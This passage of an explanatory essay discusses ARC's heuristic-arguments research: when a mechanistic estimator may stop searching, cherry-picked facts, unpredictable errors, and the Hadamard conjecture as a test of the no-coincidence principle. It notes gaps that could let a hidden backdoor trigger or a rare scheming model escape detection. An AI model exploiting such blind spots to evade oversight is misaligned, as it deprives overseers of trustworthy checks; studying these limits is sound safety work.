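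ARC has not yet run this procedure successfully on a network where every layer learns, so Christiano's estimate of a less than 50% chance that explaining a network is about as easy as training it still seems fair. If explaining turns out to be much harder, the relocation argument is right about the computation required. Everything would have a short explanation, but there would be too little computing power to find it.

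### Deciding that nothing is missing

Even a search that takes little compute needs a stopping rule. Under the matching sampling principle, ARC could keep adding advice until the estimator matches sampling. That target is reasonable for averages but far too weak for rare catastrophes.

Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, and the estimator may take as long as a million runs of the network. The output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so its variance is also about one in a billion, and the principle allows a squared error of

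10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵

An estimator that answers "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousandth of what the accuracy requirement allows, even though it hasn't found the trigger. With a budget of less than about a billion runs, zero is always accurate enough, because ordinary sampling would usually give the same answer. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but this is a hope that the formal conditions don't guarantee.

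A set of true facts can also mislead. ARC illustrates how an estimator should learn from facts with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each of the twenty digits is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90.

Now suppose someone reveals only the digits that are 5 or higher. These nine digits add up to 60. The estimator still counts the other eleven as 4.5 each, so the estimate rises to 109.5. Revealing only the eleven low digits would instead bring it down to 58.5. The true sum is 78. All the revealed digits are correct, and revealing the rest would fix either estimate, but anyone who stops early gets an estimate skewed in whichever direction the person choosing the digits prefers.

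Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss this problem, cherry-picking, in an appendix to their 2022 paper. In the digit example, the remedy is to know how the facts were chosen. Someone who knows that all the high digits have already been revealed can infer that the other eleven lie between 0 and 4. Counting each of them as 2 gives an estimate of 82, which is close to the true value.

For a neural network, an automatic search would choose the facts instead of a person, and that search can be biased without anyone intending it. A search that looks hardest for reasons why a model is safe will mostly find such reasons.

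ARC later tried to state a general principle that would exclude predictable mistakes of this kind, namely that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The model for this is the law of iterated expectations in probability theory: your best guess at what you will believe after learning more is what you believe now. If you expected new evidence to raise your estimate, you should have raised it already. For an estimator G, a quantity Y and two sets of arguments, the smaller contained in the larger, ARC wrote this as

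G( G(Y | larger set) | smaller set ) = G(Y | smaller set)

In the digit example, someone who knows only the digit for √101 estimates 90.5, and should expect their estimate after learning the digit for √102 to be 90.5 on average. The estimate fell to 90, but they could not have known in advance which way it would move.

A working version of this principle would suggest stopping the search once nobody can predict the direction of the next revision. But the equation proved a poor guide to building an estimator. A program could cheat by detecting questions about its own estimates and returning whatever the equation requires. The equation also refers to the estimator's own code, so it gives little help with estimating simple quantities.

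The ARC researchers then tried an external standard, which requires the errors to average out over a specified collection of problems. One of their two test problems was the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum with one term for each way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, and each term is the product of the chosen entries. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

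This small, invented table illustrates why combining arguments is hard. Someone who knows only the row totals, 3 and 7, would treat the entries in each row as equal and estimate 1.5 × 3.5 + 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5. Someone who knows only the column totals, 4 and 6, would estimate 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. An estimator that has both arguments can't average the two results, because the true value is lower than either. It has to work out what the row and column totals imply together.

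The researchers ran into obstacles on both test problems, even with a few simple arguments, and concluded that this external standard was not the right one either. They left open how to formalize unpredictable errors.

ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check that its advice is true. In the train-and-explain version, the guarantee comes from the explaining procedure, which has to produce accurate estimates on average over the random choices in training. Checking would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the length of the parameters, which is at least a billion for a network with a billion parameters. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

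A guarantee that holds on average over training runs is reasonable if the runs that go wrong are harmless or easy to spot. It is less reassuring if one run in a thousand produces a scheming model whose advice omits the scheming, because the guarantee gives no way to identify that run.

The stopping test from surprise accounting is the most promising rule ARC has proposed, since it could in principle show that something is missing before anyone knows what. But it depends on measuring the optimization that went into the network. That total is billions of bits, so even a tiny error in measuring it would hide a backdoor of 50 or 100 bits.

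### Whether surprising facts have findable reasons

ARC's best reply to the relocation argument is that the search doesn't have to check every combination of small effects. Nearly all groups of components in the invented network do nothing unusual, and the default already describes them correctly. Only departures too large to be chance need an explanation, and ARC holds that these have reasons people can find.

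Mathematics offers a lot of support for this. One of ARC's examples is Chebyshev's bias, the finding that primes one less than a multiple of four are, in a certain sense, more common than primes one more than a multiple of four. Mathematicians had a heuristic explanation for this seemingly outrageous coincidence without having an unconditional proof.

There is also some experimental support. Dmitry Vaintrob, who did a work trial of about three months at ARC, reports in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that Matolcsi tested some simple cases by sampling many circuits. As Vaintrob understood the results, simple surprising properties did tend to have explanations of the expected kind.

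Not every coincidence needs an explanation, and a critic can always construct odd facts, such as a simple program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. Hilton answers that how unlikely a fact must be before it needs an explanation depends on how complex it is to state. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and ARC doesn't expect those ten to have explanations. It expects an explanation only when a fact is so unlikely that luck probably wouldn't produce anything like it among all the equally simple statements.

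This reply is strong when someone has already noticed the surprising fact. People saw the billiard balls gathering at one side of the table and then looked for the reason. With a hidden trigger, nobody has seen anything surprising. The no-coincidence principle implies that if no explanation for a coincidence exists, the coincidence probably doesn't exist either. But failing to find an explanation doesn't show that there isn't one.

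Vaintrob had been a vocal critic of ARC. He thought its attempt to combine logic and statistics in one formal language was misconceived, and that the two only happened to appear together in examples such as the twin primes. The post partly retracts this criticism, after a conversation with Aaronson persuaded him that the no-coincidence principle connects logic and statistics, because the reasons for a circuit's surprising behaviour can include both proofs and statistical patterns.

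He still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, because of cryptography and because some true statements have no proof. He imagines a circuit that always outputs zero because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis. A complete explanation of this circuit has to include the reason the hypothesis is true.

The hypothesis in that example now has a proof, which is vastly longer than the coin-flip argument. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler, probably soon. The difference in length fits ARC's view that a heuristic reason can be far shorter than a proof. But while the hypothesis was open, the coin-flip argument could not rule out further structure that would make the hypothesis false.

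The sceptics' best-known mathematical counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi says that mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but that ARC looked for a simple argument for it and found none. ARC must therefore believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to have at the foundation of an alignment agenda.

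The Hadamard conjecture is still open. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 668 had been the smallest unsettled size for about twenty years. In August 2026, Alpöge and two collaborators, working with Claude, announced matrices for 668 and the other eleven missing sizes below 2,000. Egan and colleagues checked the matrices and list 95 sizes up to 10,000 with no known matrix, starting with 2,396.

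The presumption of independence gives very different answers here depending on the structure it starts from. The following rough calculation is not from Egan and colleagues. A table of size 668 has 446,224 signs and 222,778 pairs of rows, and each pair has about a 3% chance of agreeing in exactly half its positions. If the pairs are treated as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is about 2 to the power −670,000. That estimate makes a Hadamard matrix of this size practically impossible, but one is now known.

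Egan and colleagues explain that the new matrix comes from four sequences of 166 signs each. These sequences determine the whole matrix if they meet a condition at each of 83 shifts. Each condition has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of holding, and there are 2⁶⁶⁴ ways to choose the signs, so the expected number of solutions is around 2³³⁰.

The short advice to "build it from four sequences" thus takes success from nearly impossible to nearly certain, which supports ARC's view that the reasons for surprising facts can be short. But it doesn't explain the full conjecture, because the conditions become harder to satisfy as the size grows. For sizes somewhere above 150,000, the same calculation predicts that no solutions exist.

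The example also shows that the length of the advice is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to use. Mathematicians had known for decades how to construct Hadamard matrices from four sequences, but only about one random choice of sequences in 2³³⁵ works. The announcement doesn't explain how Alpöge and the others found theirs. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) considers this the one convincing complaint about the announcement, since readers can learn almost nothing from a giant matrix about the ideas behind it.

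The same case bears on when to stop searching. For about twenty years nobody could produce a matrix of size 668, yet one existed, and 664 signs are enough to describe it. A failed search of that kind would not be nearly enough reason to trust an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Mathematicians kept expecting a matrix to exist because they believed the conjecture, whereas people who search a network for a hidden trigger don't know whether one exists.

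The comparison is unfair to ARC in one respect. The mathematicians had no record of how such a matrix comes about, whereas whoever trains a network can observe each step as the network acquires its structure. An explainer that recorded each step would not have to rediscover the structure afterwards. How much this helps depends on whether the explainer can detect a dangerous structure while it is forming, which ARC has not yet shown on any network.
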